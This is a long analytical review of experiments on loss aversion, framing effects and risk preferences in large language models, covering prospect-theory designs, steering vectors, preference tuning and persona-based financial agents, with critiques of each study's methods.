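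The test depends on λ only if the gamble can end on either side of the reference point from one starting amount but not from the other. In the example below, the choice is always between a final amount of 1,000 for certain and an even chance of 500 or 2,000. The values use an exponent of 0.88 and no probability weighting.

| Starting amount | Sure option | Even-chance gamble | Value of sure option | Value of gamble if λ = 1 | Value of gamble if λ = 2.25 |
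| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | No change | Lose 500 or gain 1,000 | 0 | 100 | −49 |
| 500 | Gain 500 | Gain nothing or gain 1,500 | 237 | 312 | 312 |

An agent with a λ of 1 gambles from both starting amounts. An agent with a λ of 2.25 refuses the gamble when it starts with 1,000 and takes it when it starts with 500. With these amounts, an agent switches only if its λ is above about 1.84, so a test for models with a λ near 1 would need a gain much closer in size to the loss. None of the experiments below includes a problem of this kind. They can show whether describing outcomes as gains or losses changes how much risk a model takes, but not how much more weight it gives to losses than to gains.

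### Identical outcomes in gain and loss wording

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) is the closest match to the original test. Its four scenarios each put 600 units at risk: people in a disease outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of municipal equipment in a storm, and hectares of land in a wildfire. The safe option keeps a third of the units for certain, and the risky option keeps either all of them or none. Each scenario was worded once as a gain and once as a loss, so "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain."

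The six models had to answer without working through the problem first. All of them gambled more under loss wording than under gain wording. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in every run under gain wording and in 38 per cent of runs under loss wording. The share of safe choices fell least for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 97 to 70 per cent, and most for Llama 4 Maverick, from 84 to 5 per cent. These effects are large and in the direction that diminishing sensitivity predicts when the reference point moves.

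The effect has other possible explanations. Research by the psychologist David Mandel suggests that in humans it depends partly on how people read the numbers. Someone who takes "200 people are saved" to mean "at least 200" has good reason to choose that option, as does someone who avoids "400 people will die" because they take it to mean "at least 400". Models may have picked up the same reading from human text. They may also have learned the answer itself, since the disease problem is one of the most famous in psychology. Chandramouli and Gernand could not check whether their scenarios resembled anything in the training data.

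*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a case study of a model called Jev, makes both worries more serious. In the original version of a framing problem, loss wording raised the probability that the model gave to the risky option by about 34 percentage points. In an edited version, loss wording lowered it by about 11 points. The sure and risky options had the same expected value in both versions, so a stable value function with a moving reference point shouldn't produce this reversal. One model and one pair of scenarios aren't enough to establish how common such reversals are, but they show that a single framing problem is a weak basis for a general claim.

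Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read more about the options before choosing. Each model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards on matters such as cost, timing and side effects. With two cards, the gap between the wordings was smaller in every model than with none. With four, it fell to 4 points for GPT-4.1 but was 66 points for GPT-4o mini, slightly more than with none. Most of the cards contained something unfavourable about the risky option, so they could have pushed models towards the safe option under loss wording without making them less sensitive to wording. The change in prompt format between no cards and two cards may also have affected the gap.

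The comparison with people is weaker. In a survey of 198 students, those who opened at most one card chose the safe option 19 percentage points less often in the loss scenarios than in the gain scenarios. Every model showed a larger gap without cards. But each student saw the two gain scenarios first, and the loss scenarios covered different topics, so framing may not explain all of the students' gap.

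### Reasoning models and conversational models

A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem step by step before it answers, while a conversational model is trained mainly to reply directly. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared the two types in a study of 20 models and 360 people in the United States. Six of the 20 were intermediate training stages of the Olmo 3 family, so the study covered fewer than 20 distinct models.

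They used three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Option B | Expected values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair of options appeared once with the amounts as gains and once with the same amounts as losses. The researchers also varied their order, the way the odds were presented and the explanation the models were asked for. This made 324 questions, and each model answered each one 10 times.

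The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the option with the higher expected value. Their choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of an expected-value maximiser, compared with less than 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for the people. Ge and colleagues attribute the low human figure to the gambles they used, which were of a kind where people are known to depart from expected value. The conversational models didn't choose much like people either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 between its choices and people's.

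The reasoning models also barely reacted to the gain and loss frames, while the conversational models reacted more strongly than the human participants did. This is not clear evidence about reference points, because the loss frame changed the final outcomes. It turned a gain of 3,500 into a loss of 3,500, which leaves a person 7,000 poorer. An expected-value maximiser should therefore change its answer, choosing an 80 per cent chance of gaining 5,000 over a certain gain of 3,500, but a certain loss of 3,500 over an 80 per cent chance of losing 5,000.

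The score for frame consistency reflects this. If p is the share of answers that choose option A, then

frame consistency = 1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

so an agent that reverses its choice completely between the frames gets the full score of 1. The expected-value maximiser gets it, but so does a person with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters, who would take the certain gain of 3,500 and gamble to avoid the certain loss. The score can't distinguish an agent without a bend in its value function from one with the bend that causes the classic framing effect.

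An agent that always takes the certain amount, whether a gain or a loss, scores 0. An agent that always picks the first option can also score 0, and the conversational models were very sensitive to order. Their low frame consistency may therefore come from general caution or from the order of the options. An agent that answers at random gets a perfect score, because p is 0.5 in both frames. This may explain part of the surprising human result, because the human choices were much more evenly split than the models', and the parameters fitted to stated odds imply that people chose almost at random among losses.

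The fitted parameters are not very informative. Because no gamble mixes gains and losses, the data can't isolate λ, and in some fits for reasoning models it reached 1,000, the highest value the program allowed. The curvature is also doubtful. The exponent for GPT-5.1 is 0.87, but its reported 95 per cent confidence interval, 1.28 to 1.35, doesn't contain that estimate. Ge and colleagues recommend relying on the broad contrast between the groups of models rather than on the parameters.

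### Stated odds, past outcomes and explanations

An agent that manages money usually sees past outcomes rather than exact probabilities. Ge and colleagues imitated this by replacing the odds with histories of 20 or 100 payoffs, drawn at random from the same gambles. For example, a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of $100 might appear as 15 payoffs of $100 and 5 of $0. They call the resulting change in behaviour the description-history gap.

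Among the closed models, the gap was modest for the reasoning models and large for the conversational ones, whose choices moved away from expected value and became more like people's. The open reasoning models did less well than the closed ones, and most of them also moved clearly away from expected value. People, by contrast, chose more like expected-value maximisers when they saw histories.

Chance complicates this comparison. The expected values in the first pair of gambles differ by only 0.36, and with 20 random payoffs from each, the better gamble has the higher average only slightly more than half the time. Even an agent that added up the payoffs perfectly would often pick the gamble with the lower expected value. Longer histories reduce this problem, and the closed conversational models stayed closer to expected value with 100 payoffs than with 20.

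The models' choices also depended on whether the prompt asked for a letter alone, a letter with one sentence of explanation, or a letter with a brief mathematical explanation. Asking for one sentence brought most models closer to expected value, and asking for mathematics often helped less. Both kinds of explanation moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further away. More than half of the reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, hardly changed. A conversational model that writes its letter first has already chosen by the time it explains, so the mathematics may come too late to help. The experiment did not separate explaining before choosing from explaining afterwards.

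Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same family to find out why conversational and reasoning models differ. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model. Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B showed the same difference between versions trained to answer directly and versions trained to reason. When the odds were stated, the reasoning versions' choices were more consistent and closer to expected value. Training for mathematical reasoning therefore looks like the main cause.

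Olmo's developers published the intermediate stages of their models. The difference was already there after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and two later stages of training changed it little. But the developers started the direct-answer version from the fine-tuned reasoning version, so a model that had already learned to reason apparently lost the behaviour when it was trained to answer directly. This fits the explanation that calculation at the time of the choice matters more than any lasting change in preferences. To test this, researchers could stop a reasoning model from writing out its steps and see whether it then chose like a conversational one.

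All these comparisons rest on three pairs of gambles. Varying the order, frame and explanation produces many questions, but it doesn't show how the models would respond to other amounts and odds, or to gambles that mix gains and losses. The contrast between reasoning and conversational models is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence that reasoning models have no reference point is much weaker.

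### The same odds in different stories

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) came to a different conclusion about reasoning. He tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking mode. Each scenario offered three options, each worth 0.5 points on average: 0.5 points for certain, a 50 per cent chance of 1 point, and a 25 per cent chance of 2 points. The scenarios included a company merger, a career change, a championship game and several international crises. Each had one version that stressed opportunity and another that stressed threat.

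The results varied widely with the story. The table shows the share of answers across all five models that chose the certain option.

| Scenario | Gain version | Loss version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% |
| Border dispute in French | 40.0% | 24.8% |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% |
| Company merger | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% |
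| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The first four rows show the familiar pattern of more risk-taking under threat. The merger and the trade route show little difference, and the career scenario shows a strong effect in the opposite direction. Translating the border dispute into French shrank its effect by more than half. The championship game had by far the largest effect, and the reversed effect in the career scenario was about as strong as the border dispute's, although Payne writes that military scenarios produced much larger effects than civilian ones.

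The championship result is not good evidence of prospect theory. In the gain version, the game is tied with two minutes left, while in the loss version the team is 15 points behind. A coach that far behind gains nothing by protecting the score, so attacking makes sense even without any bias. GPT-4o's explanation for choosing the most aggressive option was roughly the same.

Other scenarios have a similar problem. The loss version of the career scenario describes widespread layoffs in a declining industry, which is a fair reason to apply for a guaranteed job, while the gain version describes growing fields, where a bolder choice is easier to defend. The loss version also gives only the amount of decline that each option would prevent, not the total decline without action, so there is no way to check that the final outcomes match across the two versions.

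Payne then removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and o3 the same odds in mathematical notation, and the framing effect disappeared. When the models could call the options equal, o3 did so in all 200 answers and GPT-4o in 196 of 200. When they had to pick one, both always chose the certain option, whether the problem started at the reference point or below it.

He concludes that the bias comes from the language of the scenarios. But in the mathematical prompt he also defined the value of a change as the change itself, V(Δ) = Δ, and asked for the action with the highest expected value. That rules out both loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, so indifference was the only correct answer. A fairer control would have been to give the models the odds in plain words, with no story or value function, and ask which option they preferred. The forced choices are more informative because the prompt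 gave no rule for breaking ties. They agree with the lottery experiments, in which most models also took the sure option when expected values were equal.

Payne's data support the claim that models take different amounts of risk depending on the story around the odds, and often take more when the story is about losing. That claim is narrower than the paper's title, which says that prospect theory "emerges" in language models. No option mixes a gain with a loss, so the experiment doesn't measure λ, and it doesn't test probability weighting separately. Prospect theory also doesn't explain why the effect reverses when the subject changes from a border to a career.

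### Loss framing in auctions

Auctions let researchers compare a model's choice with a known best answer. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B bid in sealed-bid auctions with three bidders. Each bidder knew what the prize was worth to it, an amount between $0 and $49. The highest bidder won but paid the second-highest bid.

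Under these rules, the best bid is exactly what the prize is worth to the bidder. If the prize is worth $30 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is $20, bids of $25 and $30 both win it for $20. If the highest rival bid is $27, a bid of $25 loses, though a bid of $30 would have won the prize for $27. Bidding below $30 never reduces the price of winning and only gives up some profitable wins. Bidding above $30 adds only wins that cost at least as much as the prize is worth.

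The models bid too low, at an average of $2.67 below value. Zhu and colleagues then changed the description but not the underlying payoffs. In the loss frame, the bidder started with an amount equal to the prize's highest possible value, and the prompt described the outcomes as losses from that amount. In the endowment treatment, the bidder also received money at the start and made any payment from it. The average bid fell to $3.44 below value in the loss frame and $3.40 below in the endowment treatment. A gain frame made little difference, with an average bid of $2.51 below value.

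Loss aversion doesn't explain this, because it gives bidders no reason to bid less than the prize is worth. Someone who bids exactly what it is worth can never pay more than that, so a lower bid prevents no loss. Moving the reference point up to the starting money doesn't change the conclusion. Every result may then count as a loss, but a more profitable result is still a smaller loss, so truthful bidding still does at least as well as any other bid, whatever the rivals do, for any positive λ and any amount of curvature.

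Loss aversion could lower the bids only if the bidder judged the payment separately from the prize. With a linear value function and a λ of 1.2, a bidder who counted the payment as a loss and the prize as a gain would pay no more than $25 for a prize worth $30. The standard instructions discouraged this separation by describing earnings as the value of the prize minus the price. Zhu and colleagues came closest to encouraging it with a mixed frame, which split each outcome into a gain and a loss and asked the bidder to weigh the two. Under this frame, the models wrote more about risk, but the size of their bidding errors did not change significantly.

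Confusion about the rules is a more likely cause. In the short plans they wrote before bidding, the models most often proposed bidding just below the prize's value to keep a profit margin. That works in an auction where winners pay their own bids, but not in this one. A prompt that emphasizes losses may strengthen this misplaced caution. In a separate task, the models ranked schools in a system where an honest ranking was always best, and most of the gain and loss framings made their rankings less accurate. Students in that task pay nothing for a place, so an aversion to paying can't explain the drop in accuracy.

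The extra underbidding may also be partly noise. The average absolute gap between bid and value rose from $3.13 to $3.73 in the loss frame and to $4.00 in the endowment treatment, but neither increase was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to current models, because the researchers chose models that still made mistakes in these auctions, and more capable ones were already bidding close to the prize's value.

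### What the designs can show

| Experiment | Same final outcomes in both frames? | Does expected value settle the choice? | Can it reveal λ? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chandramouli and Gernand | Yes | No | No, λ cancels out |
| *Mind the (DH) Gap!* | No, gains become losses | Yes | No, there are no mixed gambles |
| Payne | Unclear, and the circumstances differ | No, all options tie | No, there are no mixed gambles |
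| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, one bid is always best | No, the best bid is the same for any λ |

The third column probably explains why Payne disagrees with Ge and colleagues about reasoning models. In the three pairs of gambles, one option always has a higher expected value, so a model can choose by calculating. In Payne's scenarios the options have equal expected value, so the model has to decide on some other basis, such as the story. In two of o3's explanations, apparently from the maritime crisis, the model worked out that the options were worth the same. It then chose to send forces as a deterrent when the aim was to restore lost control, but to negotiate when the aim was to gain more control, because that carried the least risk. By Payne's count, o3 calculated expected values correctly in about 85 per cent of its answers to the military scenarios, yet the frame still affected its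 choices in two of the three English ones.

To test this explanation, researchers could give reasoning models scenarios like Chandramouli and Gernand's, with identical outcomes and tied expected values. If the explanation is right, framing effects should appear there and fade as one option becomes clearly better. Exact ties are rare in finance, but unknown odds are common. A model that can't calculate an expected value may be influenced by wording as much as one that has calculated a tie.

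The experiments also share a limitation. Their prompts set the reference point by describing something as a loss, so a change in behaviour could come from a shifted reference point or just from words such as "lose" and "threat". An agent with a trading account usually sees a balance and a list of prices, with no indication of whether to measure gains and losses from the purchase price, an earlier balance or a target. A cleaner test would give the model the same current choices after different account histories, describe every outcome as a final balance, and not mention gains or losses.

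## What raises or lowers a model's loss aversion

Most recent models weigh gains and losses about equally when a prompt offers them plain lotteries, but working agents rarely get such simple prompts. Their instructions may describe a client, set a tone or include research reports, and any of these might change how they treat losses. Experiments that vary the prompt or the model also provide some evidence about where loss aversion comes from.

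Researchers have several explanations to choose from. A model might copy the loss-averse choices that people describe in its training text. It might instead copy the advice in that text, since books on investing and psychology warn readers against loss aversion. It might work out from the prompt what sort of person it should answer as, and choose as that person would. Or training might have given it a preference of its own, which it brings to every task. The explanations lead to different predictions:

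| Explanation | λ with a neutral prompt | Effect of a different prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copying human behaviour | Near the human figure | Small, unless the prompt describes how people chose |
| Copying advice against bias | Near 1 | λ stays near 1 if the prompt calls loss aversion a bias |
| Following a suggested role | Depends on the role the prompt implies | Large, in the direction that suits the role |
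| A stable preference | Any value, but similar across tasks | Small |

More than one can be partly true. For example, a model could have a stable default that a strongly worded role overrides.

### Research papers in the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether text about loss aversion makes a model loss-averse. They offered their $6 coin flips, with losses of up to $10, to two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. Before the coin flips, the prompt contained either the title and abstract of one of the three meta-analyses of human loss aversion or no paper. They ran each model 100 times in each condition.

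GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no paper, 1.79 with the abstract by Brown and colleagues, who put the human λ at 1.96, and 1.04 with the abstract by Yechiam and Zeif, who put it at 1.07. The third abstract, with a human λ of 1.31, had an effect in between. GPT-4o accepted about twice as many bets with Yechiam and Zeif's abstract as with Brown and colleagues'. The difference in λ was smaller when the researchers supplied the full papers. It was 1.52 with Brown and colleagues' paper and 1.08 with Yechiam and Zeif's.

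Yechiam and Tarabeih call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a paper that describes loss aversion as a bias makes the model more biased. But GPT-4o may just have been following instructions, since every prompt that included a paper came with an instruction to answer using "only" the information provided. An abstract about human loss aversion contains little that helps with a coin flip except the coefficient, which the model can apply by division. Someone who weights losses 1.96 times as much as gains should risk up to 6/1.96 = $3.06 to win $6. They would take the bet with a $3 loss and refuse the one with a $4 loss, which gives a score of 1.75 on this test.

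| Human λ in the abstract | Score if a model applied it exactly | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.96 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.17 |
| 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

GPT-4o's scores are close to what this calculation predicts. Qwen2.5-72B's score with the first abstract is much lower, so it can't have applied the coefficient consistently.

The runs without a paper also lacked the instruction to use only the information provided, so the rise from 1.09 to 1.79 reflects two changes. Comparing one abstract with another avoids this problem, but it only shows how a paper affects a model told to rely on it. An agent that found the same abstract while researching a trade might ignore it. A fairer test would include the abstract as background and ask the model to make as much money as possible.

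The experiment also doesn't show that training on papers about bias makes models biased. GPT-4o's training text almost certainly included many descriptions of people who weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains, yet its λ was only 1.09 when the prompt contained no paper. This is evidence that models don't simply copy human behaviour.

Yechiam co-wrote one of the three papers, but the main result doesn't depend on that paper, because the large change came with Brown and colleagues' abstract. The age of the models is a bigger concern. Both are conversational models that their developers have since replaced. Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test any reasoning models, which were much less sensitive to wording in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*.

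### Reports of what other people chose

In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models the results of an invented study in which people accepted or refused six coin flips, then offered the models the same flips. In the loss-averse version, most people had refused every bet with a loss of $4 or more. In the gain-seeking version, most had accepted every bet with a loss of up to $6.

| Reported behaviour | Score if a model copied the majority | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B |
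| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss-averse, 10,583 people | 1.75 | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse, 43 people | 1.75 | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking, 10,583 people | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain-seeking, 43 people | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

The second column assumes that a model copying the loss-averse group takes the $3 bet, on which people were evenly split. Qwen2.5-72B's scores match that column almost exactly, so the model probably copied the reported majority's choices. GPT-4o's scores moved in the same direction, but by less.

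The size of the invented study made no significant difference. It should have mattered to a model using the study as evidence about people. If 55 per cent of 43 people refuse a bet, the split is 24 to 19, which chance could easily produce, whereas the same percentage of 10,583 people would be strong evidence. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copy behaviour without statistical reasoning. But a model that treated the reported answers as a hint about what the user wanted would also ignore the sample size.

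The abstracts affected GPT-4o much more than Qwen2.5-72B, while the reported choices affected Qwen2.5-72B more. A general tendency to imitate people doesn't easily explain this, since the more imitative model should have responded more to both.

Yechiam and Tarabeih's clearest evidence of faulty imitation comes from two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. Some prompts reported that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which shows a liking for Tenits. Others reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that people like more money. The models favoured Tenits about equally in both cases. But both sets of prompts also stated that people "tend to treat them differently", so a careful reader might have inferred a preference for Tenits even from the second set.

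The share of runs that followed people's preference fell from 37.5 per cent when choosing the popular currency meant giving up no expected value to 17 per cent when it meant giving up half.

A check on the coin flips is consistent with this. GPT-4o normally answered the bets one at a time, but in this check it answered all six together. The reported human choices then affected its answers only for the bet with a $6 gain and a $6 loss, where refusing costs nothing. Comparing the bets apparently helped the model identify when refusing would lose money. Listing outcomes together had a similar effect on the ratings in Marks and Vollberg's experiment.

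### Two ways of inducing fear

Fear tends to make people more sensitive to losses. *Sparks of Rationality* tested whether it does the same to language models, mainly the small Qwen3 reasoning models. The researchers offered 50–50 bets with every combination of a gain and a loss from $5 to $14. For each loss L, they estimated the gain G at which the model would accept half the time:

G = a + λL

Here a is a fixed amount the model requires before it accepts any bet, and λ is the extra gain it requires for each extra dollar of possible loss. With a neutral prompt, λ was about 1. Several models that answered without reasoning gave nonsensical results, such as accepting a bet more often when the loss was larger.

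The first way of inducing fear was a persona prompt that told the model to pretend to be a frightened human who felt unsafe and expected the worst. Qwen3-4B then refused every bet with a possible loss. λ can't be estimated from these refusals, because any value above 2.8, the highest ratio of gain to loss on offer, would explain them equally well. The model also refused nearly all gambles that involved only gains, so the prompt had made it unwilling to gamble in general.

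The model's written reasoning suggests that it was following a role. On a question about taking money today or tomorrow, Qwen3-8B began by noting that the user wanted it to act afraid, then tried to work out what a frightened person would choose. Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what causes an answer, however. An anger prompt had the opposite effect, and the model accepted more gambles, even ones that lose money on average.

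The second method changed the model's activations, the internal numbers it produces while processing text, rather than the wording of the question. The researchers used comments labelled by emotion to find a pattern of activations associated with fear, then added this pattern, called a steering vector, while the model was answering. Qwen3-4B's choices still depended on the stakes, but the model now accepted bets only if they offered a fixed extra gain.

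A higher a means an agent is more reluctant to gamble at all, which matters less as the stakes grow, while a higher λ means it gives losses more weight at every size. Suppose one agent has a λ of 1 and requires an extra $2, while another has a λ of 1.4 and requires nothing extra. Both need a $7 gain to risk $5, but to risk $14, the first needs $16 and the second $19.60. The steering vector also raised λ in some tests, so fear may have increased both the reluctance to gamble and the weight given to losses.

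Confusion may also explain some of the change. In one published example with a strong fear vector, Qwen3-8B's output strayed from the question and repeatedly returned to what it was supposed to choose. Steering also made the models' choices slightly less consistent overall.

The same experiments provide further evidence against simple copying. People usually ask more for an object they own than they would pay to buy it. Economists often attribute this pattern, called the endowment effect, to loss aversion. The classic demonstration, which appears in many textbooks, used mugs. Yet all the models tested would pay more to buy mugs, notebooks and similar items than they would accept to sell them. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3-4B's average minimum selling price was $5.17 and its average maximum buying price was $7.89.

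The researchers suspected that the model treated selling as getting rid of something unwanted, but the selling price stayed below the buying price even in a version where someone asks to buy an item that the owner received as a gift. They suggest that models trained to be helpful may default to a fair price instead of bargaining for themselves. The words "minimum" and "maximum" in the questions could also have made the two prices differ.

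### Steering risk-taking inside Gemma

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, built a steering vector from a model's own choices instead of an emotion. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and proceeded in three steps:

1. They asked the model to choose between two gambles with possible prizes of $0, $50 and $100. They kept the gamble it chose, replaced the other with a random new one, and repeated this 3,000 times. Gambles that the model likes survive for longer, so the results show how much it likes each kind.
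2. They asked the model to describe the appeal of each gamble in one word, and recorded its activations.
3. They used a regression to find which activations best predicted how much the model liked a gamble. The regression weights became the steering vector.

Adding the vector from Gemma's choices made the model choose risky options more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. A vector based on the difference between words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect. The vector from Gemma's choices also changed Gemma's assessments of how risky 150 everyday events were, such as bungee jumping or betting on horses. Subtracting it made Gemma's comments on such events more disapproving.

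These results show that researchers can adjust something inside the model that affects how readily it gambles, but they don't show that it is specifically a preference about risk. The vector comes from the strength of the model's preference for each gamble, and almost anyone would prefer a gamble with a better chance of $100. Adding the vector may therefore make all gambles more appealing to the model, much as better odds would.

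The evidence for one stable preference is also mixed. The researchers built a second vector from the highest price Gemma would pay for each gamble. If both vectors represented the same preference, they should have been similar throughout the network. They were fairly similar in the last layer (correlation 0.64), but the correlation was close to zero in layer 10 and −0.63 in the first.

The researchers tested the effect on decisions with only four choices, and they used the same four to pick the layer where steering worked best, which probably makes the effect look larger than it is. None of the four was a mixed gamble, so the experiment can't measure λ.

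### What further training changes

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared models before and after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. They gave the models a 13-question survey that financial planners use with clients, on which a higher score means more willingness to take risks. They also made the prompt's tone cautious, neutral or aggressive.

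They also had each model choose between random lotteries and tried to predict its choices with many formulas from economics, including prospect theory. The last column shows how often the best formula was right on new lotteries, where guessing would be right about half the time.

| Model | Score, cautious prompt | Score, neutral prompt | Score, aggressive prompt | Choices predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
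| Llama-3.1-8B, before instruction training | 21.4 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 14.7 | 25.6 | 42.2 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before instruction training | 17.9 | 26.9 | 38.2 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 15.9 | 22.7 | 44.6 | 83% |

Instruction training made the models' choices more predictable, but it also made their attitude to risk easier to change. For Llama, the gap between the cautious and aggressive prompts grew from about 10 points to 27. This fits the role explanation well, since a model that has learned to follow instructions should be better at acting cautious or aggressive. It also helps explain how a model can have a precise λ under one prompt and a very different one under another.

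Prospect theory wasn't the best formula for any of the six models in the study, so λ may not summarize their choices well. This matters less for the newer models in Marks and Vollberg's experiment, most of which chose close to expected value.

Wang, Li and Chen also conclude that models trained on human feedback are harder to predict than instruction-trained ones, but their comparison doesn't support this. They seem to base it on a mathematical version of Qwen and on a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its own reasoning model's answers, and such imitation is not training on human feedback. The ordinary instruction-trained versions had been trained on preferences. Wang, Li and Chen also report that reasoning models often got stuck and gave no final answer, which may be why the best formula predicted only 60 per cent of the DeepSeek model's choices.

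They next tried to give the models a chosen attitude to risk. Showing a model up to 40 examples of the desired choices in the prompt did not help. Further training worked much better, especially direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair. One target was prospect theory with a λ of 2.25 and a reference point of 500. After DPO, the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B matched 92.6 per cent of the target's choices on new lotteries. The exact formula would match only 94.7 per cent, because the target's choices were partly random.

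This may not mean that the model learned to be loss-averse. In the example question that Wang, Li and Chen publish, all the prizes are between $100 and $200. Measured from a reference point of 500, they are all losses, so λ cancels out. The accuracy figure would be evidence about λ only if many of the other questions had prizes both above and below 500.

Models that DPO had made more risk-seeking with lotteries were also more willing to take financial risks on another survey. Their answers about health, ethics, recreation and social life changed much less.

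### Agents that choose for a client

An agent that manages someone's money should take account of that person's tolerance for losses, but it may infer that tolerance from a stereotype. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus made more cautious choices when assigned the attributes of a sexual minority or a person with a physical disability. In *Evaluating AI for Finance*, Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025) asked models to score the risk appetite of clients whose profiles differed in attributes such as country and gender, and the scores varied significantly with those attributes.

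Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B with 400 invented personas, half men and half women. The models first classified each persona's attitude to risk. Then, acting as that persona, they divided $10 between shares and government bonds, and finally chose between lotteries and sure amounts.

| Measure | Llama, men | Llama, women | OLMo, men | OLMo, women |
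| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
| Average amount in shares | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Fitted λ | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The difference between men and women was very large when the question was about the persona's character, smaller when the model invested money, and almost absent in the lotteries. Liu and colleagues consider the third result a failure and the first two reasonable, because women are more risk-averse than men on average in many human studies. For an individual client, the third result is arguably the best, because an adviser learns very little about a particular woman from a classification that labels almost every woman risk-averse.

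The lottery results are weak evidence about loss aversion. The sure amounts were spaced logarithmically between each lottery's two outcomes, which is impossible between a loss and a gain, so no lottery could have mixed the two. Choices between losses alone can't normally reveal λ. The published formulas still produce an estimate because they include λ in the value of the lottery but not in the sure amount, which they leave in dollars.

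In this set-up, λ mostly compensates for β, the exponent for losses. For Llama's male personas, β was 1.12 and λ was 0.52, which together give a $200 loss a value of about −196. So a λ of 0.52 doesn't mean that the model gave losses half as much weight as gains.

Liu and colleagues then used DPO to match the models' answers more closely to each persona. Llama's λ fell from 0.42 to 0.16 for personas who like risk in both gains and losses, and rose from 0.32 to 0.55 for personas who avoid risk in both. OLMo's λ moved in the same directions but by less than 0.06. In the published version, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) add a Risk Disparity Score for judging whether a model's answers suit the persona, and conclude that DPO can improve the loss-related parameters.

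This improvement probably wouldn't help a client. In the first version, Liu and colleagues count a higher β as more willingness to gamble over losses, but under the standard formula it means less. With an exponent above 1, an even chance of losing 1,000 is worse than a sure loss of 500. The training labels also came from the classification task in which Llama called 94.5 per cent of the women risk-averse, so training on them could strengthen the stereotype. It would be better to ask clients which mixed gambles they would accept and test the agent on new ones.

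### How much stays the same across tasks

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a stable preference. The study tested six recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on three tasks: steering a drone past obstacles, deciding how urgently patients needed care, and choosing an investment strategy. In each task, the model first rated how risky the situation was and then picked one of five actions, from cautious to aggressive, so that its judgment of the risk could be separated from how boldly it acted.

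Five of the six models had the same order from most cautious to most aggressive in all three tasks. Grok 4, the exception, was the most aggressive in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Excluding it after seeing the results makes the agreement look better than it was. Even so, if the rankings were random, the chance that some five of the six models would have the same order in all three tasks would be at most about 1 in 2,400.

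This stability concerns caution in general. None of the tasks measured λ, and a model may be cautious with patients for reasons unrelated to how it weighs losses. Sun and colleagues also did not test whether the order would hold under a persona prompt or after a frightening story. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) fitted prospect theory to several models in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* and found that most were risk-neutral, which suggests that by default models usually choose between lotteries by something close to expected value.

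The experiments are consistent with models having a default λ near 1, which the prompt can easily override. Training text that advises against bias may contribute to this default, and so may the ability to calculate. Mathematical training seems to bring models' choices closer to maximizing expected value. Copying human loss aversion is the least convincing explanation for recent models' choices, although training text probably shapes how they talk about gains and losses, as the base model's ratings suggest.

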